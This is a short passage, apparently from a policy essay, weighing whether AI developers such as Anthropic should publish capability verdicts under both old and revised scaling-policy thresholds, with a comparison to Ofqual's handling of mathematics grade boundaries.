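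That is a good argument against freezing thresholds but a weaker one against double verdicts or a waiting period, since both let a company change whatever it likes. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of Anthropic's rewrite, points out that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might, yet people easily got the impression that the policy was a binding commitment. If Anthropic had published verdicts under both wordings from the start, that impression could not have lasted long.

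Judging models against both the old and new thresholds could still discourage good revisions. A company that improved a badly drawn threshold might face headlines that its new model had failed the old threshold, so it might decide not to make the change. Ofqual took a similar risk with its mathematics grade boundaries, but it could justify the decision with nine years of results from its reference test, whereas an AI developer would have no comparable evidence.
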